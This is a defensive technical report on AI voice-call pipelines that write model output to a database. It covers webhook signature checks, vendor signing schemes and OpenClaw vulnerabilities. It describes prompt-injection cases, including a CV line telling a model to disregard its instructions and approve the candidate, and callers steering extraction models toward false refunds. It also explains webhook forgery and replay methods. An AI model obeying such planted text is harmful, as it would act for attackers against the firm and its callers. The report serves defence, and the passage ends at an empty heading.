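# Prompt injection and forged webhooks in AI pipelines that write model output to a database

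## From a phone call to a database row

Many companies use AI systems to answer their telephones and store the results of each call in a database. Usually a separate company, the voice vendor, runs the phone agent or the transcription. When a call ends, the vendor automatically sends the results to its customer's server in a webhook, which is an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser sends to a website. A program on the server then writes the contents into a table. An attacker can corrupt that table by forging a webhook, so that the message comes from someone other than the vendor. Another method is prompt injection, where the message may be genuine but contains words an attacker chose in the hope that a language model will follow them as instructions.

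This report uses an invented appliance-repair firm as its example throughout. The firm pays a voice vendor to answer its phone. The vendor posts each finished call to the firm's server, and the firm's application adds a row to a table named `calls`, whose five columns hold the caller's phone number, the transcript, a summary, the account number and any refund request. Staff see the rows on a dashboard. Every night an AI agent, meaning a language model that can act through other software, reads the new rows and drafts refunds. In this report, "customer" means the company that buys the vendor's service, here the repair firm, and "caller" means the person on the phone.

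### The path of one call

Suppose a caller rings to say that the firm charged twice for a dishwasher repair. *Voice agent architecture* (Hall, 2026), a guide from the voice-software company LiveKit, describes three components that handle the conversation. A speech-to-text model turns the caller's audio into text, a large language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model speaks it. *ElevenAgents*, documentation from the voice vendor ElevenLabs, adds a fourth component, a model that decides whose turn it is to talk. If each stage waits for the one before, the caller hears a reply after two to four seconds. Production systems overlap the stages to get below one second, which leaves little time to inspect what the caller said before the model responds. Some newer models take in audio and return audio directly, so the stored transcript may not be what the model worked from.

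The conversation model can also call tools, which connect it to other systems. In the dishwasher call, it might look up the caller's account or the price of a pump.

After the caller hangs up, a model goes over the transcript. It writes a summary, judges whether the call succeeded and turns the conversation into named fields, a step called extraction. In ElevenLabs' *Data collection*, the customer defines each field by an identifier, a type (string, boolean, integer or number) and a plain-language description, which becomes part of the model's instructions. One sample description asks for any order or reference number the customer mentioned. The repair firm has two such fields: `account_number`, and `refund_request`, a string that states what money the caller wants back. If the transcript doesn't contain the answer, the value should come back empty. Amazon's call-centre service also extracts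 invoice numbers and reservation IDs from calls with human agents, according to AWS's *Information extraction*.

The vendor then sends the webhook. ElevenLabs sends it when the call has ended and the analysis is complete. Retell AI sends several events, listed in its *Retell webhooks overview*, including `call_ended`, which lacks the analysis, and `call_analyzed`, which includes it. Speechify's *Post-call webhooks* describes one signed message per conversation, containing the transcript and the extracted data. The differences are small, and all three companies suggest the same destinations, such as a customer-relationship system or a data warehouse. Vendors may also deliver the same call more than once. If the customer has turned on retries, ElevenLabs repeats a failed delivery after increasing delays of up to 30 minutes, according to its *Webhooks* documentation.

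The request arrives at the endpoint, a web address on the firm's server. Retell AI requires this address to be publicly reachable, so unless the firm restricts access, anyone who learns the address can send requests to it. The program that processes requests, called the handler, should first check that the vendor sent the request, usually with an HMAC (a code that only holders of a shared secret can compute). It then parses the body, extracts the relevant fields and inserts them into the database.

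Little may happen between the call and the database row, as sample code shows. In ElevenLabs' *Post-call webhooks*, a handler copies the summary, the verdict on the call and the full transcript directly into a customer record, with a one-line comment where the signature check belongs. A handler posted in reply to *Help me make an end of call report*, a thread on the vendor Vapi's support forum, stores the transcript and call details without checking the sender, and has no comment about the missing check.

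At the repair firm, the staff and the nightly agent read the row, but its contents can also be used in a later phone call. ElevenLabs shows customers how to store the topics of a call, taken from its summary, and pass them to the phone agent when the same person calls again, so that the agent seems to remember. Words from one call then enter the model's input in the next.

### Who can influence each field

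ElevenLabs' published example payload (the body of the webhook) records a 22-second conversation in which a user named Angelo asks for a fun fact about the company. It has no phone number and no extracted fields. The full schema, in ElevenLabs' *Get conversation details*, has places for both. The table below includes them because the repair firm's row depends on them.

The payload ends with a block named `conversation_initiation_client_data`, which holds settings and values from the customer's server or the client program that opened the conversation, according to ElevenLabs' *Personalization*. For a web call, the client program often runs in the caller's browser, where the caller can alter what it sends. The block may include overrides, which replace the agent's prompt or greeting for one conversation; ElevenLabs disables these by default for security reasons. It also includes dynamic variables,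 which are named values that ElevenLabs inserts into prompts and greetings. On ElevenLabs' public page for talking to an agent, these variables can come from the page's web address, according to *Dynamic variables*, so anyone with the link can edit them.

ElevenLabs documents what each field holds. The right-hand column is mostly an inference from where the value originates.

| Field | What it holds | Who can influence it |
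|---|---|---|
| `type`, `event_timestamp` | Kind of event and its time | Vendor |
| `agent_id`, `conversation_id`, `status` | Identifiers and state of the conversation | Vendor |
| `user_id` | The customer's own ID for the end user | Customer; on a web call also the caller, through the client program |
| `transcript`: `role` | Speaker label, user or agent | Vendor |
| `transcript`: `message` in user turns | What the caller said | Caller, by way of the speech-recognition model |
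| `transcript`: `message` in agent turns | What the agent replied | Model, steered by the customer's prompt and the caller's words |
| `transcript`: `tool_calls` | Requests to other systems | Model, and through it the caller |
| `transcript`: `tool_results` | What those systems returned | Customer, or a third party whose text the system holds |
| `time_in_call_secs`, `conversation_turn_metrics` | Timings | Vendor |
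| `feedback` | Likes and dislikes; in the schema also a rating and a free-text comment | Caller |
| `metadata`: start time, duration, cost, charging | Measurements and billing | Vendor, though the caller decides when to hang up |
| `metadata`: `deletion_settings` | How long the vendor keeps the data | Customer |
| `metadata`: `authorization_method`, `termination_reason` | How the client gained access; why the call ended | Vendor |
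| `metadata`: `phone_call.external_number` (schema only) | The other party's phone number | Caller on incoming calls, since callers can falsify caller ID; customer on outgoing calls |
| `analysis`: `transcript_summary` | Summary of the call | Model, working from the caller's words and the agent's |
| `analysis`: `call_successful`, `evaluation_criteria_results` | Verdicts on the call | Model; the customer writes the criteria and the caller supplies the evidence |
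| `analysis`: `data_collection_results` (empty in the example) | Extracted values, each with a written rationale | Model; the customer writes the descriptions and the caller supplies the words |
| `conversation_config_override`, `custom_llm_extra_body` | Replacement prompt, greeting, language or voice; extra model settings | Customer; also the client program, where the customer allows overrides |
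| `dynamic_variables` | Named values such as `user_name` | Customer, client program, tool results, or whoever edits a public link; vendor for names that begin with `system__` |

All five columns in the repair firm's `calls` table draw on values listed in this table that the caller can influence. The values that only the vendor controls are mostly identifiers and timings, which `calls` doesn't include.

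The contents of one field can also affect others. In the published example, the variable `user_name` has the value "angelo". The agent opens with "Hey there angelo", almost certainly because the greeting contains that variable, and the summary then reports what Angelo said. A value that somebody typed before the conversation began now appears in the agent's half of the transcript and in the summary, where nothing marks it as typed. A first name does no harm, but a longer piece of text could get there the same way.

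### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Prompt injection happens when a model follows text that it was meant to treat as data. Developers typically join their own instructions and outside text into a single prompt, then rely on the model to keep the two apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. The security foundation OWASP has ranked the risks to applications built on language models since 2023, and its latest list, OWASP (2026), appeared in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited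 Incidents* (2026) reported that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third time running, although the number of recorded incidents is fairly low.

SQL injection is much older, and its target is the database. Programs give commands to most databases in SQL, and a program becomes vulnerable when it builds a command by pasting outside text into it. In SQL, a single quotation mark ends a piece of text. If the repair firm's handler pastes a transcript between two such marks, a caller who says "don't" will break the command. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the transcript, tries to read the remaining words as SQL and reports an error. An attacker would follow the apostrophe with valid SQL. PortSwigger's *SQL injection* describes this as input that breaks out of its data context. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection*, an attacker can read, change or delete records and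 sometimes run commands on the machine itself.

David C considers it dangerous to assume from their similar names that SQL injection and prompt injection have the same fix. A parameterised query sends the command and the values to the database separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. At the repair firm, a correctly parameterised query can save a transcript to the `calls` table without harming the database, but the transcript may still contain a sentence addressed to the nightly agent.

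### Who sent the message, and who wrote the words?

A defender has to ask both questions separately about every row. A valid signature is evidence about the sender but not about who wrote the text, because the vendor signs a transcript full of planted text exactly as it signs any other. A handler might also screen every transcript for suspicious wording and still accept a bland, well-formed refund request from someone who has never dealt with the vendor. Four kinds of attacker can exploit one gap or the other.

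If the handler doesn't check who sent a webhook, an outsider who knows the endpoint's address can forge one without making a phone call. Vendors publish the format of their payloads, so the address is the main thing left to discover. The outsider can fill in every field, including those that normally only the vendor controls. They can write a refund request directly, with any account number, instead of tricking a model into extracting one. They can also add text aimed at the nightly agent.

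A caller has less freedom than someone who forges a webhook, but the webhook from a real call passes every origin check because the vendor did handle the call. The caller directly controls only the user turns of the transcript. A model writes the summary, the account number and the refund request, so the caller has to get it to write the wrong thing. Anyone with a phone can try as often as they like, and the firm can hardly stop taking calls.

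The third party may never contact the firm. For example, the phone agent might look up the price of that dishwasher pump in a supplier's online catalogue. The catalogue entry comes back as a tool result, the model reads it as it composes its reply, and the vendor includes it in the transcript. Whoever wrote the entry has then placed text in the firm's database, even though the caller was honest. ElevenLabs also lets customers set dynamic variables from tool results, which gives such text a second way into the agent's prompt.

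A compromised vendor is the hardest case. An intruder in the vendor's systems, or a dishonest employee, can rewrite transcripts or invent whole calls and send them with valid signatures, so neither the speaker labels nor the signature can be trusted. Someone who steals the signing secret, from the vendor or from the repair firm's own server, can do nearly as much. The handler cannot tell these messages from real ones, so the firm has to limit what a database row can trigger, for instance by requiring a person to check with the caller before any money moves.

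## How a signature shows who sent a webhook

An endpoint address that nobody could guess, such as one ending in a long random string, is a weak defense against forgers. It serves as a password, but too many people and programs can see it. The vendor keeps it on a settings page, and web servers and proxies usually log the address of every request. *Secure webhooks*, from the telephony company Twilio, warns that a password placed in a web address can end up in logs and source control. A random path can end up in the same places. The sample messages in *Webhook Fundamentals*, from Telnyx, another telephony company, include the endpoint's address in a field named `delivered_to`, so a program that stores the whole message also stores the address.

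A secret address also doesn't show the firm whether anyone has changed a message. *Verifying Webhook Signatures*, from the messaging service Sent, treats the endpoint as public and the signature check as the security boundary.

The vendor and the firm agree on a signing secret in advance. For each webhook, the vendor computes a short code from the secret and the message, then sends the code in a header without sending the secret itself. The firm repeats the computation with its own copy of the secret and accepts the message only if the two codes match.

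### How an HMAC works

Most of these codes are HMACs, a construction that *HMAC* (Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti, 1997) set out for general use. An HMAC needs a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice today, produces a 32-byte digest. Nobody should be able to recover an input from its digest, or to find two inputs with the same digest (a collision).

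The obvious way to sign a message, hashing the secret followed by the message, is unsafe with SHA-256 and the older MD5 and SHA-1 because it allows a length-extension attack. These functions split the input into blocks, and a compression function mixes each block in turn into an internal state. The digest is the state after the last block, so an attacker who has seen one signed message knows that state and can mix in more blocks without knowing the secret. This produces a correct signature for a longer message, made up of the original, some padding that the hash function adds, and whatever the attacker appended. The attacker needs to know the secret's length but can try the likely ones. A strict JSON parser would probably reject the longer message because of the padding in the middle, but the safety of a signature shouldn't depend on the parser.

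HMAC avoids the problem by hashing twice:

```
HMAC(K, text) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ text ) )
```

Here `H` is the hash function, `K` the secret key and `text` the message. `‖` joins two strings, and `⊕` (XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. `ipad` is the hexadecimal byte 36 repeated to fill one block, and `opad` is the hexadecimal byte 5c repeated to the same length. The inner hash covers the key and the message, and the outer hash covers the key again and the inner digest. An attacker sees only the outer digest, so they never learn the inner state they would need to extend the message.

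Nystrom (2005), in *Identifiers and Test Vectors*, published keys and messages with their correct results, so that programmers can test their code. In one example the key is the four letters `Jefe`, and the message is the 28-byte question "what do ya want for nothing?" SHA-256 works in blocks of 64 bytes, so the computation goes as follows:

1. Write the key in hexadecimal, `4a 65 66 65`, and add 60 zero bytes to fill a block.
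2. XOR the block with `ipad`. The result begins `7c 53 50 53` and continues with sixty bytes of `36`.
3. Append the message and hash all 92 bytes. This gives the 32-byte inner digest.
4. XOR the block from step 1 with `opad`. The result begins `16 39 3a 39` and continues with sixty bytes of `5c`.
5. Append the inner digest and hash these 96 bytes.

The published result is `5bdcc146bf60754e6a042426089575c75a003f089d2739839dec58b964ec3843`. A program that produces anything else from this key and message has a bug. For a webhook, the key is the signing secret instead of `Jefe`, and the message is the text that the vendor signs instead of the question.

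Bellare (2014) recounts in *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* that the original proof of HMAC's security made two assumptions about the hash function. One was that the compression function is pseudorandom, meaning that nobody without the key can tell its outputs from random strings. The other was that collisions in the whole hash function are hard to find, in a weak sense. Later attacks showed that the second assumption is false for MD5 and SHA-1, which left HMAC without a proof for those two functions, although nobody had broken it. Bellare then proved HMAC secure from the first assumption alone. Twilio, which still uses SHA-1 by default, tells customers in *Security* that the known collision attacks on SHA-1 don't carry over to HMAC, and the newer proof supports that.

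The proofs also assume that the key is random and secret. Krawczyk and colleagues strongly discourage keys shorter than the digest, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256. If the secret is a short word, an attacker who has one genuine message can test guesses without contacting the firm. The danger is greatest where customers choose the secret themselves, as in Vapi's *Server authentication*.

A few vendors still support older methods. *API Settings*, from the telephony company Vonage, lists a signature made with a plain MD5 hash alongside several HMACs, and labels the MD5 option legacy and not recommended.

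### Checking a webhook, step by step

Suppose the repair firm's vendor follows Standard Webhooks, an open specification for webhook headers and signatures. The project exists because every vendor used to invent its own format. *The Webhook Standard* says that nobody built common tools as a result. Each request carries the headers `webhook-id`, `webhook-timestamp` and `webhook-signature`. OpenAI uses the same headers in webhooks that announce finished model jobs, as shown in the sample request below from its *Webhooks* documentation.

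The handler first reads the **raw body**, the exact bytes of the request, and keeps them unchanged. Many web frameworks parse JSON automatically, and a developer may then turn the parsed data back into text and check the signature against that text. Retell AI's *Secure the webhook* warns that this can change the spaces or the order of the fields, which makes a genuine message fail the check. Some frameworks also trim spaces from the ends of form fields, and Twilio says customers must switch this off. Reading the raw body mainly prevents false rejections. ElevenLabs doesn't retry a delivery that the handler refuses with 401, the usual "unauthorized" code, so a false rejection would lose the firm that call.

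Next the handler rebuilds the **signed string**, the text from which the vendor computed the code. Zapier's *Verify signatures*, from an automation company that follows the specification, gives it as the id, the timestamp and the raw body, with dots between them. For OpenAI's sample request the string begins like this and continues with the body:

```
wh_685342e6c53c8190a1be43f081506c52.1750287078.
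```

Because the id and the timestamp are part of the signed string, an attacker can't reuse an old message's signature on the same message with a new timestamp. The signature doesn't protect anything outside that string, so if a vendor repeats the event type in a separate header, the handler should use the copy in the body.

The handler then computes the HMAC of the string with its own copy of the secret. This stops outsiders who know only the endpoint's address and anyone who alters a message in transit. The signature header can hold several signatures, each labelled with a version, and *standardwebhooks 0.1.0*, a library for the D programming language, skips any version it doesn't recognise. If none is left, the handler must refuse the message. An attacker can write anything in the headers, so the handler may use a header to choose among keys it already holds, but it must never take a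 key from a header or let one switch off the check.

The **comparison** of the two codes should take the same time whatever the attacker sends. An ordinary comparison can stop at the first character that differs, as Sent's *Webhook Security* explains, so it may take slightly longer when more of the leading characters are right. An attacker who could measure the difference would find the correct code one character at a time. A SHA-256 code written in hexadecimal has 64 characters with 16 possible values each, so the attacker would need at most 1,024 different guesses, each repeated many times to average out network delays. Those delays make the attack difficult over the internet. Preventing it takes one line of code, because most languages have a comparison function for this purpose, such as `hmac.compare_digest` in Python.

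A correct code shows that the vendor once signed the message, but not when. Someone who finds a genuine webhook in a log file or a debugging tool could send it again with its original signature. The handler therefore checks the timestamp and refuses messages that are too old. Five minutes is a common limit. Retell AI uses it, the email service AhaSend gives it for checks with the Standard Webhooks libraries, and Telnyx's *Module*, the reference page for a Ruby library, gives it as 300 seconds. Retell AI's code also accepts timestamps up to five minutes in the future, to allow for differences between clocks.

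OpenAI keeps trying to deliver a webhook for up to 72 hours, so a retry can arrive after this short limit has passed. Vendors can keep retries valid by putting a new timestamp on every attempt and signing it again. Skovik, another service that follows the specification, does this but keeps the same id, according to its *Receiving webhooks*.

An attacker can still resend a stolen message within the five minutes, and a second copy of the dishwasher call could produce a second refund. The handler therefore **checks the message id** against a list of ids it has already processed. The attacker can't change the id without breaking the signature. The same check catches the duplicates that OpenAI says it sometimes sends itself. To catch retries too, the firm should keep each id for at least as long as the vendor may keep resending the message. For this check, ElevenLabs suggests using the event's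 timestamp together with identifiers such as `conversation_id`.

Saving the id and the new row in a single database transaction is safest, because the database then stores both or neither. If the server saved the id but crashed before saving the row, it would treat the vendor's retry as a duplicate and lose the call. The database should also reject duplicate ids, because Telnyx warns that copies of an event can arrive at the same moment.

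The handler **parses the body** only after it has verified the signature. Otherwise, a stranger could send a malformed or deeply nested message that exploits a bug in the parser or uses up the server's memory, and code could act on a field before the handler knows who sent it. The handler must still read the whole body to check the signature, so it needs a size limit from the start. Vendors also expect a quick response. OpenAI tries again if it gets no response within a few seconds, so slow work belongs in a queue, and Telnyx tells customers to verify an event before queueing it.

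### How the vendors' schemes differ

Every vendor in the table offers a way to identify the sender, but a handler written for one vendor will usually reject messages from another. In the table, "key" means whatever the vendor signs with.

| Vendor | Signed string | Algorithm | Time window | Key | If the customer changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Rebuilt by the vendor's code library | HMAC | Checked by the library | Secret created for each webhook | Customer has to add the check |
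| Retell AI | Raw body, then the time in milliseconds | HMAC-SHA256 | 5 minutes | Account's API key | Vendor signs every request |
| Vapi | Customer chooses the format | Bearer token, OAuth 2.0, or HMAC with a hash the customer chooses | Optional timestamp header for HMAC | Customer's own secret or token | No credential until the customer adds one |
| OpenAI | Id, time and raw body, with dots between | HMAC-SHA256 | 5 minutes in the Standard Webhooks libraries | Secret created for each endpoint | Vendor signs; customer can process events unchecked |
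| Standard Webhooks | The same | HMAC-SHA256 or Ed25519 | 5 minutes in its libraries | Shared secret, or the vendor's private key | Depends on the vendor |
| Twilio | Web address and form fields; for JSON, an address that includes a hash of the body | HMAC-SHA1, or SHA-256 by choice | None | Account token, or a separate shared key | Vendor signs with the account token and SHA-1 |
| Telnyx | Time, a vertical bar, then the body | Ed25519 | 5 minutes in its Ruby library | Vendor's private key | Vendor signs every event |

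Twilio's scheme is weaker against replay because it has no timestamp. A genuine request copied from a log will pass the signature check until the key changes, so a firm that uses Twilio has to rely on identifiers in the message, such as the call ID, to detect replays.

Twilio signs the address as well as the contents, so a message sent to the firm's test server will fail at the live server, which has a different address. Retell AI signs only the body and the time. If the firm uses one API key for both servers, a message meant for the test server would also pass at the live one during the five minutes it is valid. ElevenLabs and OpenAI create a separate secret for each webhook or endpoint, which prevents this without signing the address.

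Signing the address also often causes trouble, because the handler has to use exactly the address that Twilio used. A proxy may have added a trailing slash, and Twilio leaves out the port number for voice calls over HTTPS but keeps it for text messages. For ordinary form data, Twilio sorts the fields by name and joins names and values with no separator, so two different sets of fields can produce the same string. A forger would still need a genuine request to start from and could only move the boundaries between its fields. For JSON, the signature covers the address, which contains a hash of the body. The handler has to check both the signature and the hash, because if it checks only the signature, it will accept any body.

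The damage from a stolen signing key depends on what else the key can do. Retell AI signs webhooks with an API key, which programs also use to control the customer's account. Twilio by default signs them with the account's master credential. Anyone who copies either key from the webhook server can do far more than forge webhooks. In September 2026, Twilio's *Webhook Configuration API is now in Public Beta* (2026) announced that customers can create separate signing keys. Twilio's *Sign webhooks with shared keys* explains that this keeps the account credential safe if a signing key leaks.

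Customers also have to know that a signature exists. *Webhooks docs*, a July 2026 notice from the voice vendor Smallest.ai, announced that the company's guide now explained the signature header, the algorithm and the need for the raw body. Before that, customers could learn these details only by studying the requests or the platform's source code.

### Alternatives to HMAC

A **bearer token** is a fixed password that the vendor sends in a header with every request. Vapi describes it as the most common of the options it offers customers. It is simple to check, but anyone who sees one request can copy the token and use it to send their own messages, whereas an HMAC copied from one message is useless for any other. The token also doesn't protect the body from changes, so the firm relies entirely on the encrypted connection for that.

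With OAuth 2.0, the vendor regularly fetches a new token from a server that the firm chooses. Tokens in Vapi's and Twilio's examples last an hour, which limits the damage from a stolen one. However, according to Twilio's *Authenticate webhooks with OAuth 2.0, Basic, or Digest*, Twilio drops a webhook if it can't get a token after two quick retries, and it may drop others over the next five minutes. Twilio advises customers who use tokens to keep checking signatures.

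An **IP allowlist** accepts connections only from the vendor's known network addresses. Retell AI publishes a single address to allow. Twilio has no fixed range, so its customers can't use this method for webhooks. An allowlist identifies the vendor's machine but not the account behind the message. Another customer of the vendor could enter the repair firm's endpoint in their own settings, and the vendor would then send that customer's webhooks to the firm from the permitted address. The firm can detect these messages by checking for a signature made with its own secret. An allowlist is still useful as a second barrier because it keeps most strangers from reaching the handler.

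**Mutual TLS** requires both sides of an encrypted connection to prove their identity with a certificate. When a browser opens a secure website, only the website has to do this. With mutual TLS, the vendor sending the webhook must also prove that it holds a private key. This proof covers only the connection, which many firms end at a load balancer that decrypts the traffic. A program that receives the message behind the load balancer, or reads it from a queue an hour later, cannot repeat the check. It can recheck a signature at any time if the firm has kept the raw body and headers.

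A **public-key signature** uses two keys. The vendor signs with a private key that it never shares, and customers check the signature with a public key that can't produce signatures. Telnyx uses a public-key method named Ed25519. The Standard Webhooks specification also allows Ed25519, and Starbridge's *Signature Verification* describes one service that uses that option. The specification's official libraries support only HMAC, according to *standardwebhooks 0.1.0*, which may be one reason HMAC is more common.

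Public-key signatures need one extra check if a vendor signs for all its customers with the same private key. An attacker could open an account with the vendor, say whatever they want on a call, and forward the resulting webhook to the repair firm, where its signature would be valid. The handler therefore has to confirm that the message names the firm's own account, agent or phone number. HMAC doesn't need this check if each customer has a separate secret.

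The methods differ most after a break-in at the firm. An HMAC secret has to be on the server in usable form, so an intruder who copies it can forge webhooks until the firm replaces it. A firm that uses bearer tokens can store only a hash of the token, which is useless to someone who steals a backup. An intruder on the running server can still read the token as it arrives. With public-key signatures or mutual TLS, the firm holds nothing that would let a thief pose as the vendor. An intruder with full control of the server could write to the `calls` table directly, so the difference matters when someone obtains only a configuration file, or when the firm has removed an intruder who kept a copy of the secret.

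Firms need to be able to replace an HMAC secret without losing webhook calls. Prividium's *Verifying Signatures* shows how Standard Webhooks does this. During the changeover, the vendor sends two signatures in the same header, one for each secret, and the handler accepts the message if either matches. Twilio instead has customers keep both keys on the server and uses a header to identify which key it used.

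### The limit of a valid signature

Svix, a webhook software company, notes that a matching HMAC proves origin and integrity. It doesn't prove that the content is true. Suppose a caller gives the repair firm's phone agent a neighbour's account number and falsely claims to have been charged twice. The extraction model puts the number in `account_number` and the claim in `refund_request`. The vendor signs both values, and the webhook arrives within five minutes under a new id, so it passes every check. The handler then adds a refund request for the wrong account to the `calls` table.

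## How webhook verification fails in practice

Most of the cases below come from OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on a person's own machine and connects it to messaging apps, a browser and the command line. It became very popular within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026, and people soon reported hundreds of security flaws in it. An optional voice-call plugin lets the agent make and take phone calls through the telephony companies Twilio, Telnyx or Plivo. Like the repair firm's handler, the plugin receives webhooks about calls and acts on their contents. Public notices called advisories describe the flaws and their fixes, and many flaws also have a number in the international CVE list.

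### No check at all

Developers often start from sample code, so a missing check in a sample can end up in real systems. Vapi publishes a "skill" for setting up webhooks, a file of instructions and sample code that a coding agent such as Claude Code reads before it does the job. It contains two sample servers, one in JavaScript and one in Python. Both read the type of each message and act on it at once. When an end-of-call report arrives, they print the summary at the point where the repair firm's handler would add a row. The file defines a `verifyWebhook` function further down, but neither server calls it.

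The fix is to check the signature at the top of the handler and refuse the request if the check fails. Nothing visibly breaks without the check, because genuine webhooks arrive either way. The repair firm can find out whether the check is missing by sending an unsigned webhook to a test copy of its server and looking for a new database row. It should run that test automatically, since a later code change could remove the check.

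### A missing key that turns the check off

Some handlers do contain a check but skip it when they have no key to check with. In outline, the faulty logic looks like this:

```
if a key is configured:
    refuse the message unless its signature is valid
process the message
```

If someone forgets the key or misspells the name of the setting, the handler fails open, accepting every message. OpenClaw's voice-call plugin had this flaw, CVE-2026-26319, in all versions up to 2026.2.13. The operator has to copy Telnyx's public key into the plugin's settings. If that setting was empty, the plugin could treat anyone's request as a Telnyx event, according to GCVE's *OpenClaw is Missing Webhook Authentication in Telnyx Provider Allows Unauthenticated Requests* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The attacker needed only to reach the endpoint of an installation with the plugin enabled.

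As of version 2026.2.14, the plugin rejects any configuration without the key, according to the changelog in OpenClaw's *fix(voice-call): fail closed when Telnyx webhook public key missing*. Developers can still turn the check off with `skipSignatureVerification`. This setting is off by default, and enabling it triggers a prominent warning at startup.

OpenClaw had already fixed the same mistake in its connection to the messaging app Telegram, in version 2026.2.1. Telegram sends a secret token in a header, but earlier versions of OpenClaw might not check it if no secret was configured. GCVE's *OpenClaw has a Telegram webhook request forgery* (2026) notes that an attacker could then forge the sender's ID. A list of permitted senders doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can use the ID of someone on the list. OpenClaw now will not start in webhook mode if the secret is missing or empty.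 An empty secret is also dangerous with HMACs, because many libraries accept an empty key and an attacker can compute the same HMAC.

### Proxies that change what the handler sees

Many applications sit behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and forwards them to the application. Twilio's signature covers the public address, but the handler may receive only an internal one and have to reconstruct the public address. Proxies usually add headers such as `X-Forwarded-Host`, which holds the host name from the original request. But if the proxy doesn't overwrite existing copies of these headers, the client can supply its own.

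The code that OpenClaw replaced shows that, before version 2026.2.3, the voice-call plugin took the host name from the first of these headers it found, no matter who had written it. Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* explains that this flaw, CVE-2026-28465, meant an outsider could get forged call events accepted in some proxy setups. In the US government's vulnerability database, the security company VulnCheck scored the flaw 8.2 out of 10 but rated the attack as complex (NVD, *CVE-2026-28465 Detail*, 2026).

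A forger who sends a false header still can't produce a valid signature without the key. Corgea doesn't describe an attack, but one seems possible under Twilio's scheme. Suppose an attacker has a genuine request that Twilio signed for the repair firm's test server. The live server should reject it, but if the attacker adds a header naming the test server, the live handler will check the signature against the test server's address and accept the request, as long as the two addresses are otherwise the same.

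The fixed plugin ignores forwarded headers unless its settings allow them. An operator can list permitted host names or the addresses of trusted proxies. One of the new tests sends a forwarded header naming an attacker's domain and confirms that the plugin uses the `Host` header instead. The client also sets `Host`, so the safest course is to put the public address in the plugin's `publicUrl` setting and never derive it from a request. For people who can't upgrade at once, Corgea recommends stripping forwarded headers before requests reach the application. The plugin also exists under an older package name, `@clawdbot/voice-call`, which has no published fix.

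A proxy can also make a request from the internet look as if it came from the same machine. OpenClaw's plugin for BlueBubbles, which carries iMessages, trusted any request from the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to connect to itself. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), proxies typically connect to OpenClaw over this address, so requests they forwarded from the internet bypassed the webhook password. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26316* (2026) describes the plugin accepting loopback requests even when the password was wrong.

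OpenClaw had to fix the BlueBubbles plugin again within days. CVELogic's *OpenClaw* describes a remaining path that let some requests in without a password if the operator hadn't set one. The plugin had several code branches for deciding which requests to trust, including guesses based on loopback and proxy details, and the fix replaced them with a single authentication path. A handler shouldn't treat a network address as proof of identity when requests pass through a proxy.

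### A development switch left on

Developers often test webhooks on their own computers, which a vendor can't normally reach. A service called ngrok gives a local program a public address. Addresses on its free plan can change, and Twilio's signatures then stop matching. The voice-call plugin therefore had an option, `allowNgrokFreeTierLoopbackBypass`, that accepted Twilio webhooks with invalid signatures if they came through ngrok over the loopback address.

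The loopback condition excluded almost nobody, because part of ngrok runs on the developer's machine and forwards requests from the whole internet over loopback. OSV's *OpenClaw Twilio voice-call webhook auth bypass when ngrok loopback compatibility is enabled* (2026) confirms that anyone who could reach the public address could send forged events while the option was on. The option was off by default, so the danger arose when developers turned it on and left the endpoint exposed.

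OpenClaw kept this bypass when it fixed the forwarded headers in version 2026.2.3, and said so in the changelog. It removed the bypass in 2026.2.14. The option still exists, but it now only helps the plugin work out the public ngrok address, and the signature must be valid for that address. This is better than a sterner warning because it deals with the reason developers wanted the option. If the repair firm needs an option that skips verification, its live server should not start with that option on.

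### Rebuilt JSON in place of the raw body

The function that the Vapi skill offers for checking signatures has a fault of its own. It computes the HMAC from this text:

```
const payload = JSON.stringify(req.body);
```

Here `JSON.stringify` rebuilds the text from the parsed message. A comment in Retell AI's sample code forbids the same expression:

```
// Use raw body for signature verification, not JSON.stringify(req.body).
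```

The Vapi line comes from `setup-webhook/SKILL.md` in the company's GitHub repository, `VapiAI/skills`, and other sites carry copies. A security audit on the directory skills.sh called the line brittle and recommended using the raw body.

A made-up message shows the problem. The first line is what a vendor might send, and the second is what JavaScript produces after parsing and rebuilding it:

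```
{"name": "Jos\u00e9", "refund": 80.0}
{"name":"José","refund":80}
```

Both lines carry the same information, but their bytes differ, so their HMACs differ too. The faulty check will work if the vendor writes JSON exactly as JavaScript does. If the vendor's format differs only in how it writes accented letters, the check will pass every test that uses text without accents and fail when a caller has a name like José.

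Developers have run into failures like these. In *Webhook Signature Verification*, a thread on Retell AI's community forum, a developer couldn't get any webhook to pass verification. The reply offered sample code containing the call that Retell AI's documentation now forbids, although it told PHP programmers to use the raw body. It also mentioned reports that accented Spanish characters in transcripts cause failures, which rebuilt JSON could explain.

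These false rejections become a security problem when a developer gives up and removes the check. Other faults create the same temptation. In *VAPI is not sending HMAC details into header*, a thread on Vapi's support forum, a developer had configured an HMAC, but the signature header never arrived. Vapi's support bot suggested recreating the credential, which the developer had already tried, and then contacting the company. The thread ends without a solution. A developer in that position can refuse every call or accept unsigned ones. Neither thread records what the developer did next.

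Ready-made verification code would spare developers some of this trouble, but Vapi's official libraries include none, according to *Vapi Webhooks* by the webhook company Hookdeck. Hookdeck also warns that the function `verifyVapiSignature`, named in one tutorial, does not exist.

A program can keep the raw body and still use parsed JSON everywhere else. In Zendesk's *Verifying webhook authenticity*, the framework saves a copy of the original bytes just before parsing them. The drawback is that the framework parses the message before the handler checks the signature.

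### Replays that look new

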